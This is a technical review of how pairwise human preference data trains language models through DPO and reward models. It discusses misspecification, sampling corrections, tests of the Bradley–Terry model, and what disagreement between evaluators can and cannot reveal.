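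Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. For example, if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the trained policy copies the distribution of preferred responses. Their experiments support this as practical advice better than the derivation does. Improving the preferred responses consistently helped DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

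### Margin and connectivity

When the Bradley–Terry model does hold, a developer can choose pairs solely to make its reward estimates more precise. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons needed to rank responses correctly depends partly on the margin, which is the true reward difference between two responses. An estimate of that difference puts the two responses in the right order whenever its error is smaller than the margin.

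Connectivity makes the idea of connected components a matter of degree. For any two reward functions the developer might fit, there is a ratio between how much they disagree on the compared pairs and how much they disagree on the responses that matter in use. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is near zero, two functions can look almost the same on the compared pairs but rank other responses quite differently. The researchers' bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

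Simulations with 16 responses per prompt varied the quality of the rejected responses from very poor to very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, using labels from another reward model.

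| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets above it in the table despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test prompts.

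### When the policy cannot express the rewards

DPO can be misspecified even when evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It considers only rewards implied by a trainable policy, and a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so the true rewards may not be among them. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards minimise the weighted divergence given earlier, where each pair's weight is the number of times it was compared. They call this a projection of the true rewards onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express.

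Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. A positive θ makes response 1 the most likely and response 2 the least likely, and a negative θ does the reverse. The true rewards rank responses 1 and 2 above response 3, but no θ can make both more likely than response 3.

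Comparisons of response 1 with response 3 pull θ up because response 1 usually wins them, while the other comparisons pull it down. The researchers calculated the results for two sets of counts. AuxDPO is their modified version of DPO.

| Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 | Method | θ | Policy (1, 2, 3) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
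| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward below the reference model's. More labels in the same proportions would not help. Coverage is not the problem either, since the reference model produces each response equally often.

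The two routes from comparisons to a policy give different results here. With unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, a flexible reward model would recover the true reward differences, whatever the proportions in which the pairs were compared. Reinforcement learning would then search for the best θ under those rewards, so the policy's limits would restrict the final answer without distorting the rewards.

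AuxDPO is designed to reach that answer without a separate reward model. During training, it adds an adjustable number δ to the implied reward of each response in a record. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would leave the best policy the same, at least for small departures from the reference model. In the example, δ must therefore be equal for responses 1 and 2. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ accounts for, so the comparisons of 1 with 3 no longer distort θ.

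The method relies on an approximation that is accurate for large β. DPO's figures in the table correspond to β = 1, where the exact best θ is about −1 and its average reward is 1.42. AuxDPO therefore moves in the right direction but only half as far as it should.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of the exam questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead and held some back for testing, it scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model and test that they report, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

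AuxDPO's advantage was also significant when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, as expected if a limited policy class causes the problem. However, AuxDPO also adds two trainable numbers per record and several new settings, so some of the gain may come from these additions. In these experiments, AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the processors, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

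### Pairs and records selected after the choice

So far, the developer has picked the pairs before evaluators chose. If the model is correct, this is safe even when the developer uses earlier labels to decide which pair to show next. Selecting pairs after evaluators have chosen needs more care, and econometricians worked out the main cases in the 1970s.

In 1978 McFadden studied how people choose where to live. A city has too many homes to include them all in the calculation, so he used the chosen home and a sample of the others. Let V_i be the fixed part of the utility of option i, and let q(S|i) be the probability that the analyst draws the set S when the person has chosen i. If the logit model holds for the full set of homes, then

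P(i chosen, given S) = exp(V_i + log q(S|i)) / Σ exp(V_j + log q(S|j))

where the sum runs over the options in S. The analyst can correct for the sampling by adding log q to each utility, provided that every option in S could have led to the same set if the person had chosen it. If every option in S would have led to it with equal probability, the corrections cancel and the analyst can ignore them.

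Suppose users see responses A, B and C together and pick one, and the developer records the pick with one of the two rejected responses. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, users pick A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. If the developer draws the rejected response at random, A wins 88% of its records against C, just as it does in direct comparisons.

Now suppose the developer always records the strongest response the user passed over, to make the comparison hard. All of A's wins are then recorded against B. A and C appear together only when the user picked C, so C wins every recorded comparison between them. The correction can't fix this because q(S|A) is zero for that pair.

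Charles Manski and Steven Lerman dealt with a different kind of selection in 1977. Transport researchers often found it cheaper to interview people at bus stops and car parks than at home, so the sample depended on the choice under study. Manski and Lerman showed that analysts can correct for this choice-based sampling if they know what share of the population chooses each option. They weight each person by their chosen option's share in the population divided by its share in the sample.

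In a logit model with a separate constant for each option, the unweighted estimates are wrong only in those constants. A planner who wants to know how fares affect bus use can therefore leave the sample unweighted. This exception helps little with preference data, because each response's reward serves as its constant, so the errors fall on the rewards.

Filtering records by outcome is a form of choice-based sampling. Suppose a developer worries that evaluators favour long answers and discards half of the records in which A beat B. The odds of A over B fall from 2.7 to 1.35, and the estimated gap falls from 1 to 0.31. More generally, if the developer keeps each record with a probability k(y) that depends on the winner y, training recovers r(x, y) + log k(y) instead of r(x, y). The developer can undo this change by weighting each remaining record by 1/k(y), if they have saved the filtering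 rule.

### Testing whether the model fits

An analyst can test the Bradley–Terry model by adding the log-odds around a closed loop of comparisons. As Xing sets out, rewards that fit a connected set of comparisons exist if and only if every loop sums to zero. For the loop A over B, B over C and C over A, the original rice example gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The version with three equal percentages gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no rewards fit it exactly.

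With 100 independent labels for each pair, a triangle's sum has a standard error of about 0.39 when the pairs split 73 to 27, so a sum of 1 would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero. A sum of 0.2 would need about 1,500 labels per pair to be two standard errors from zero. An analyst who checks many triangles should expect a few large sums by chance, and therefore needs a joint test.

Xing ran such a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two language models. The test treats each vote as a comparison between models rather than individual responses. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the total variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. Only 0.8% of simulations reached 4.2%.

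This is good evidence of a misfit, but the misfit is small, about 0.003 bits of information per comparison. The evidence weakens if ties count as half a win each (p = 0.06). Xing points out that uneven attention or pooling votes over many prompts and voters could produce the misfit. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test based on the distance between a set of choice probabilities and the nearest Bradley–Terry model, and proves that no test can detect departures much smaller than those this test detects.

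Data can pass the loop test even when the rewards are wrong. The filter based on winners adds log k(y) to each reward, and these additions cancel around every loop. Xing notes that the effect of a consistent preference for a familiar format cancels in the same way. The test can't be applied to a dataset with one pair per prompt, because it has no loops.

Luce's axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and they usually test the logit model by checking whether it holds. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how text violates IIA with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" should win half the time with or without "feline" on the list. But a logit model that fits an even split between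 "dog" and "cat", and treats "feline" as equal to "cat", predicts that adding "feline" cuts the share of "dog" to a third.

Xu and colleagues find the problem mild with pairs but serious with longer lists. They describe queries that contain one concise response from GPT-3.5 and three similar, more detailed ones from GPT-4. Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer detail and choose among the three at random. Evaluators choose each detailed response 23% of the time and the concise one 30%, so a logit model gives the concise response the highest reward. If evaluators instead rank all four and the developer splits the rankings into pairs, a detailed response beats the concise one 70% of the time, which matches the share of evaluators who prefer detail.

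*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews several tests of IIA, including those of Hausman and McFadden and of Small and Hsiao. These tests estimate the model with and without one of the options and check whether the estimates agree. In simulations by other researchers, they often rejected IIA when it was true, even with very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false.

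Seshadri and Ugander prove that, in the worst case, the number of choices any test needs grows at least with the square root of the combined size of all the choice sets. For 30 responses, that square root is about 127,000 if the test covers every possible set, but only about 30 if it covers every pair. This lower limit comes with no method that attains it, but it suggests that testing comparison data is far more feasible than testing IIA in general.

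An analyst can also refit the model under other weights, for example by giving every pair equal weight however often evaluators saw it. If the model is correct, the fitted gaps should change only by sampling error. If they change by more, the analyst can check whether the trained policy changes enough to matter. If it does, the developer has to decide which comparisons the model should get right, and could weight the pairs by how often they are likely to matter in use.

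Munos and colleagues avoid choosing weights at this stage by training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one evaluators would prefer. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for each compared pair approaches the true choice probability, however the pairs are sampled. The model doesn't give each response a single reward, so the developer needs another rule for turning its predictions into a policy.

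## Finding out what disagreement between evaluators means

Suppose 60% of evaluators choose response A over response B. Very different groups of people could produce that split. Every evaluator might waver and choose A 60% of the time. Alternatively, 60% of evaluators might always choose A and 40% always choose B. Or 20% might always choose A while the other 80% have no preference and pick at random because they have to give an answer.

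The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.41 in all these cases, but a developer has reason to treat them differently. If evaluators waver, more labels will average out the noise. If evaluators fall into two camps, more labels won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whose preference to follow or give different users different answers. If most evaluators have no preference, the developer may do better to drop the pair or ask a clearer question.

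Even one person's record can be ambiguous. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers a user who picks one model's answers over another's in 60% of comparisons. That user might attend fully to every comparison and prefer the first model's answer 60% of the time. Or the user might attend to only a fifth of the comparisons, always prefer the first model's answer in those, and choose at random in the rest.

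### More rankings than numbers

Suppose for now that every evaluator has a strict ranking of the responses. Three responses allow six rankings. The shares of evaluators who hold them add up to 100%, so five of the shares are free to vary. Comparisons of A with B, B with C and A with C supply only three numbers. In the rice example, both of these populations produce the observed 73%, 73% and 88%:

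| Ranking, best first | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 58% | 46% |
| A, C, B | 15% | 21% |
| B, A, C | 15% | 21% |
| B, C, A | 0% | 6% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 6% |
| C, B, A | 12% | 0% |

In Population 1, 12% of evaluators want the exact reverse of the most common ranking, while nobody in Population 2 does. A developer worried about serving a minority badly can't tell these populations apart, however many pairwise labels they collect.

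Asking evaluators to pick the best of all three responses supplies the two missing numbers. B would be the favourite of 15% of evaluators in Population 1 and 27% in Population 2. In both populations, 73% prefer B to C, and those among them who don't pick B as the best must rank A first, B second and C third. Subtracting B's share of first choices from 73% shows that 58% of evaluators have this ranking in Population 1 and 46% in Population 2. The same method gives the shares for the other five rankings.

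With four responses, the choice probabilities for every possible menu no longer determine the share of evaluators who hold each ranking. There are 24 rankings and therefore 23 free shares. The six pairs provide one independent probability each, the four sets of three provide two each, and the full set provides three, for a total of 17, which is six fewer than needed.

### Swaps that leave every choice probability unchanged

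Molinari traces the general random utility model to work by Block and Marschak in 1960. The general model doesn't assume that utilities follow a particular distribution, such as a Gumbel or normal one. If there are no ties, a distribution of utilities predicts the same choices as the distribution of rankings it implies.

In 1998 Peter Fishburn showed that two distributions of rankings can agree on every choice probability. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, present his example with an apple, a banana, cherries and a dragonfruit:

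| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | apple, banana, cherries, dragonfruit | banana, apple, dragonfruit, cherries |
| Population 2 | apple, banana, dragonfruit, cherries | banana, apple, cherries, dragonfruit |

Everyone in both populations ranks the apple and the banana above the cherries and the dragonfruit. Half of each population prefers the apple to the banana, and half prefers the cherries to the dragonfruit. If a menu includes the apple or the banana, a person's choice depends only on how they rank those two. Their ranking of the cherries and the dragonfruit matters only when those are the only two options. The choices therefore show how many people hold each preference, but not whether the people who prefer the apple are the same people who prefer the cherries.

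This could matter for language models, where the apple and banana might be a long and a short accurate answer, and the cherries and dragonfruit a long and a short inaccurate one. In Population 1, half the evaluators consistently prefer long answers and the other half consistently prefer short ones. In Population 2, no evaluator consistently prefers either length.

Caradonna and Turansick call the change from one population to the other a swap. A swap exchanges the lower parts of two rankings that have the same options in the top group but order both the top group and the rest differently. They prove that a sequence of swaps connects any two populations with the same choice probabilities on every menu. Each swap need not move everyone who holds a ranking.

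In 2022, Turansick gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the data to fit only one distribution of rankings. The conditions hold exactly when no two rankings in the population can swap their lower parts to produce new rankings. A swap needs at least two options in each part, so the problem arises only with four or more responses. Fishburn showed that, in general, choices do not even determine which rankings occur in the population.

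### Ruling out rankings in advance

An analyst can get a unique answer by assuming that nobody holds certain rankings. Chambers and Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, prove that a model with a unique answer can allow at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 rankings of n options. That is all six rankings for three options and 18 of the 24 for four. For nine options it is 1,794 of 362,880, so the analyst would have to rule out more than 99.5% of them. The limit applies even when people choose from every menu.

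One well-known restriction is single crossing. Suppose evaluators can be lined up by their taste for length so that, for any two responses, everyone before some point on the line prefers the shorter and everyone after it prefers the longer. In the rice example, let A be the longest response, C the next longest and B the shortest. The pairwise percentages then locate the switching points, and only one population fits:

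- 12% rank B first, C second and A third.
- 15% rank B first, A second and C third.
- 46% rank A first, B second and C third.
- 27% rank A first, C second and B third.

This answer is precise only because of the assumption about length. Populations 1 and 2 in the first table violate that assumption and fit the comparisons just as well.

Another approach is to have evaluators choose between lotteries over responses. For example, an evaluator might choose between response B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) reviews Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's result that, if everyone maximises expected utility, choices between lotteries identify the distribution of utilities across people, up to each person's zero point and scale.

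Lin's proof uses money prizes and needs only pairwise comparisons. It compares one fixed lottery with slightly altered versions of it. The comparisons for each direction of change give the distribution of one weighted sum of the utilities, and the distributions of all such sums determine the joint distribution. Lin also shows that the result depends on how people treat risk. It holds if they are averse to disappointment in a particular way, but fails under another common model, weighted expected utility, when there are four or more prizes.

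### Wavering, settled disagreement and forced choices

So far, a distribution of rankings could describe either different people or one person on different occasions. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate these possibilities and add a third, that some evaluators have no preference. They describe each evaluator's attitude to a pair with two numbers. One is a, the probability of having no preference. The other is m, the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. Three quantities then summarise the group:

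- μ is the average of m, or the net preference for A.
- τ is the variance of m between evaluators, or the persistent disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same m and 1 if the group is evenly divided into two settled camps.
- α is the average of a, or the share of answers with no preference behind them.

On a form without an abstain option, evaluators with no preference are assumed to toss a fair coin. A's choice probability is then (1 + μ)/2, so a 60–40 split gives μ = 0.2. The paper proves that the split is compatible with every combination of τ and α that satisfies

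0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

and with no others. The limits exist because someone who often has no preference can't also have a strong average leaning. At 60–40, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8. If α is 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. More labels of the same kind would measure μ more precisely without narrowing these ranges.

A 50–50 split shows the extremes:

| Behind the 50–50 split | τ | α | Same evaluator changes answer when asked again | Evaluators who would abstain |
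|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal, settled camps | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The last two columns suggest how to tell these groups apart. Asking the same evaluators twice identifies τ, because settled evaluators repeat their answers. τ is twice the difference between the rate at which two evaluators disagree and the rate at which one evaluator changes their answer. When answers split 60–40, two evaluators disagree 48% of the time. If evaluators also change their own answers 48% of the time, they are all equally unsettled, and if they never do, there are two camps. If they change 30% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.30) = 0.36.

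Repeated labels don't show why an evaluator changed answers. With τ = 0.36, α could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. An abstain option identifies α directly, but not τ. If half the evaluators abstain and μ is still 0.2, τ could be anywhere between 0 and 0.46. An analyst needs both repeated labels and an abstain option to identify both α and τ.

By the paper's variance formulas, estimating τ for a single pair in this example to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 evaluators who each label the pair twice, plus enough ordinary labels to estimate μ precisely. Estimating α equally well takes fewer than 100 labels if evaluators can abstain.

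A developer can estimate the average τ across a dataset much more cheaply. For each of 1,000 pairs, one evaluator could label the pair twice and another could label it once. The gap between the within-evaluator and between-evaluator disagreement rates would give the average τ to within about 0.09. This average would show whether settled disagreement is common, but not on which prompts it occurs.

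The method assumes that an evaluator's second answer is independent of the first, given that evaluator's stable preferences. An evaluator who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make noise look like stable disagreement between evaluators. Spacing out the repeats and swapping the order of the responses should help.

Assuming that evaluators with no preference flip a fair coin is also favourable. Suppose a fifth of evaluators have no preference and always pick the longer response, A, while the rest split evenly. A wins 60–40, even though neither response is preferred overall. If the analyst doesn't know how evaluators with no preference choose, a forced choice no longer identifies even μ.

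Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data built to match their theorems. They simulated pairs for which the right action was to average out noise, personalise or ask further questions, and gave all three groups the same choice probabilities. A rule using only ordinary labels did little better than chance, while a rule that also used repeats and abstentions reliably recovered the right action. These simulations check the mathematics and the estimators but provide no evidence about how often real evaluators waver or have no preference.

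A high τ also doesn't prove that people hold different values, because two groups might have read the instructions differently. A single abstain button also combines evaluators who find the responses equally good with those who can't compare them. Separate buttons would distinguish the two. Developers who collect ties can also train on them, using methods such as *TODO*, a variant of DPO based on a Bradley–Terry model extended to include ties.

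### Utilities that rise and fall together

An evaluator who likes one concise answer will probably like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies such patterns with a correlated probit model, in which the utilities of the responses follow a joint normal distribution across choices. Each response's utility has its own average and variance, and each pair of utilities has a correlation.

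They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many versions of the model give the same pairwise choice probabilities. In the simplest case, all the responses have the same average utility, so every comparison splits 50–50 whatever the correlations between utilities. For example, if each person values A and B almost equally but C appeals to different people, the pairwise probabilities are the same as if all three utilities were independent.

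In general, pairwise comparisons supply too few numbers to determine the model. Each pair supplies one, the average difference in utility between the two responses divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Three responses therefore give three numbers, but the model has four free quantities: two differences between averages plus three variances of differences, minus one because the scale of utility is arbitrary. With n responses, the model has n − 2 more free quantities than there are pairs.

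Asking evaluators to choose the best of three responses provides information missing from pairwise choices. If the utilities of responses A, B and C are independent, with equal averages and variances, evaluators choose each response a third of the time. If A and B are instead nearly identical, evaluators choose C about half the time and A and B about a quarter of the time each.

The proof represents the utilities of three options as a point on a plane, which works because only differences between utilities affect choices. Three lines, one for each pair of options that could tie, divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. Pairwise choices show how much of the distribution of utilities lies on each side of each line. Adding best-of-three choices shows how much lies in each slice.

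The analyst then stretches the plane until the normal distribution is round, which changes the angles between the lines. With equal averages, each ranking's share is its slice's angle divided by 360 degrees, so a ranking held by a quarter of evaluators has a 90-degree slice. With unequal averages the formula is more complicated, but the shares still determine the angles. The analyst can use the angles to calculate how far the plane was stretched, and therefore the variances and correlations. For more than three responses, the analyst repeats this for different sets of three and uses the pairs those sets share to put the results on one scale.

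The number of three-way observations needed grows roughly with n²/ε², where n is the number of responses and ε is the permitted error. Doubling n or halving ε requires about four times as much data. No method can do much better, because every pair has to appear in enough of the sets. Halving the share of the rarest ranking multiplies the guaranteed sample size by more than 16 million, but that sample size is an upper limit and the number actually needed may be much lower.

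To test the model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave it a person's ranking of four items and had it predict that person's choice between two others. The table gives median accuracy for some of their datasets. The logit model ignores correlations. The films are those with the most ratings.

| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
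| Sushi, with every item ranked by every person | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MovieLens films | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Netflix films | 61% | 56% | 61% |

On the real data, best-of-three choices clearly improved the probit model, but mostly only to the level of the simpler logit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong differences in average popularity, which leave less for correlations to explain. The pairwise probit model did worse than logit on all four real datasets in the table. Pairwise choices can't determine the model's correlations, and in simulations it estimated correlations that did not exist.

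Correlations can still matter when a developer offers users several options. A two-item sushi menu based on the logit model contained fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two most popular kinds. The menu based on the best-of-three model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who don't like tuna. A developer who shows users two alternative answers faces a similar choice. But the study used ratings and rankings of food, jokes and films, so the size of any gain on language-model responses is unknown.

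### Types of evaluator

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses a different model, in which a response has measurable features, such as relevance and style, and each evaluator's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights differ between evaluators, and each choice follows the logistic formula.

Suppose half the evaluators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. The two halves then have equally strong but opposite preferences between any two responses, so every comparison splits 50–50. This happens whether the weights are large or small, so one comparison per evaluator can't identify them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that anonymous comparisons do not identify evaluators' average reward either.

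A single choice among three responses can distinguish evaluators who disagree from evaluators who are indifferent. If half the evaluators give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the other half give them 0, 1 and 2, evaluators choose A and C 38% of the time each and B 24% of the time. If all the evaluators were indifferent, they would choose each response a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from Jeremy Fox and co-authors, who proved it in 2012. One choice among at least three options per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, given an unlimited number of people and these conditions:

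- Extreme weights are rare enough that the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments determine it. Normal distributions meet this condition.
- The features vary in every direction around zero.
- The responses an evaluator sees do not depend on that evaluator's weights.

The case against binary comparisons is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, suggests. In this model, only exactly opposite weights cancel out. If every evaluator prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones, no two evaluators are exact opposites, so this source of ambiguity disappears. The probit result shows that other models can be ambiguous in other ways.

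Many varied comparisons from the same evaluator also identify their weights. There must be at least as many different pairs as features, and the analyst must know the evaluator's choice probability for each pair. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have very many features.

Their training method, EM-DPO, assumes a fixed number of evaluator types and trains one copy of the model for each. It alternates between two steps:

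1. Estimate how likely each evaluator is to belong to each type, from how well each copy predicts that evaluator's choices.
2. Retrain each copy on all the records, weighted by these probabilities, and update the estimated share of each type.

For example, suppose two types are equally common, and the first type's copy gives each of an evaluator's choices a probability of 0.7, while the second type's copy gives each a probability of 0.4. After one choice, the evaluator has a 64% chance of belonging to the first type. After three, the chance is 84%. A dataset that links several labels to the same evaluator therefore provides more information about types.

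One experiment simulated users with three different personalities, and each user made one choice between short phrases. Personalities 1 and 2 were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of users. The table shows how often the best copy for each personality picked the phrase that personality preferred.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
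| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The third option helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. A choice among three phrases also contains more information than a choice between two, so identification may not explain the whole gain. On these two personalities, all the methods that were not given the personalities still fell well short of DPO with known personalities. For Personality 3, ordinary DPO did best among the methods that were not given the personalities.

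In another experiment, the researchers again simulated users' preferences, drawing on poll results from each of four countries. Each simulated user answered 32 opinion-poll questions, with two options per record. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

### Choosing what feedback to collect

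Three-way choices do not replace repeated labels from the same evaluator. If 12% of evaluators rank C first, B second and A third, those evaluators may always give that ranking, or all evaluators may give it 12% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues' model separates the two only by assuming that random variation in each person's choices follows the logistic formula.

Some developers already collect richer feedback and then discard it. The InstructGPT evaluators' rankings, for example, show which preferences occur together, but that information is lost if the developer doesn't record which pairs came from the same ranking. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each evaluator and each ranking takes almost no effort. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the more general point that recording choices jointly across several menus can improve identification. In the fruit example, asking the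 same person to choose between the apple and the banana, and then between the cherries and the dragonfruit, would separate the two populations.

| Feedback | What it adds | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per evaluator | The net preference for one response | Evaluators with no preference choose at random | One label |
| The same pair twice | How much disagreement is settled | The second answer does not depend on memory of the first | A second label, and about 320 repeats to measure one pair well |
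| An abstain option | The share with no preference | Evaluators abstain when they have no preference, and only then | One more button, and some records without a winner |
| Several pairs from one evaluator | Which preferences go together | Preferences stay the same from one pair to the next | An identifier, and several labels from each person |
| Best of three | Shares of all six rankings when combined with pairs, or correlations in a probit model | Strict preferences, and normal utilities for the correlations | A third response to read, and about four times as many choices for twice as many responses |
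| A full ranking | Shares of all rankings of the responses shown | Evaluators can rank every response carefully | More reading and sorting for each prompt |
| Choices between lotteries | The distribution of utilities, including strength of preference | Evaluators maximise expected utility | Many unfamiliar questions about probabilities |

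## Training one policy for evaluators who differ

Many developers release a single model even when they know that evaluators disagree. A natural aim is then the policy with the highest average utility across evaluators. Finding it requires only the average utility gap between responses, which is far less information than the full distribution of preferences, but pooled, anonymous comparisons don't determine even that average.

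### Why pooled choices hide the average

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the low-income minority.

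Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for the 80% of evaluators with high incomes and raises it by 6 for the 20% with low incomes. The average gain is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, so the assistant should mention the grant. If choices follow the logistic formula with a noise scale of 1, high-income evaluators choose the answer that mentions the grant in 27% of comparisons, and low-income evaluators choose it in 99.8%. Overall, that answer wins only 41% of comparisons.

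An evaluator with a gap of 0.4 would choose that answer 60% of the time. The pooled figure is lower because the link function is curved, so the average of the link is not the link of the average:

E[σ(d)] ≠ σ(E[d])

Here d is one evaluator's utility gap, and E is the average over evaluators. The Bradley–Terry model converts the 41% win rate into a gap of −0.35. A population in which every evaluator has a gap of −0.35 would produce the same comparisons, and for that population the assistant should leave the grant out. More labels can't distinguish the two populations. If the minority's gain were 60 instead of 6, the average gain would rise from 0.4 to 11.2, but the answer's win rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

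*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with at least two responses and two types of evaluator, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how the responses rank by average utility. This holds for any continuous function linking evaluators' utilities to their choice probabilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a similar result for evaluators who make no errors.

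They also describe a case in which standard training puts the responses in the right order. In this case, evaluators' departures from the average utility are independent between responses and have the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The grant example breaks the same-distribution assumption because evaluators differ much more about one answer than about the other. A developer who relies on this result needs some reason to believe that no response is more divisive than the rest.

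### What standard training recovers

As Siththaranjan and colleagues show, the match between Bradley–Terry rewards and Borda counts for independently drawn pairs also holds when evaluators differ. Standard training therefore ranks responses by Borda count instead of average utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the ranking with one equation, which holds at the best fit:

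Borda(y) = Σ D(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′))

D(y′) is the share of alternatives that are y′. The right-hand side rises with r(y) and depends on nothing else about y, so a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to DPO, where a response with a higher Borda count has a higher ratio π(y)/π_ref(y).

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when evaluators make no errors, a response's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in the evaluators' rankings. Each evaluator contributes the share of alternatives that they rank below the response. An evaluator who would gain 60 units of utility from their favourite response therefore counts the same as one who would gain 6.

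The Borda count also depends on the alternatives. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types of evaluator:

| Response | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility. The table below gives the Borda counts of responses 1 and 2, which the developer samples equally often.

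| Share of response 3 | Noise scale | Response 1 | Response 2 | DPO favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 50.05% | 50.14% | Response 2 |
| 4% | 1 | 50.20% | 50.18% | Response 1 |
| One third | 1 | 52.4% | 50.7% | Response 1 |
| One third | 2 | 51.3% | 52.3% | Response 2 |

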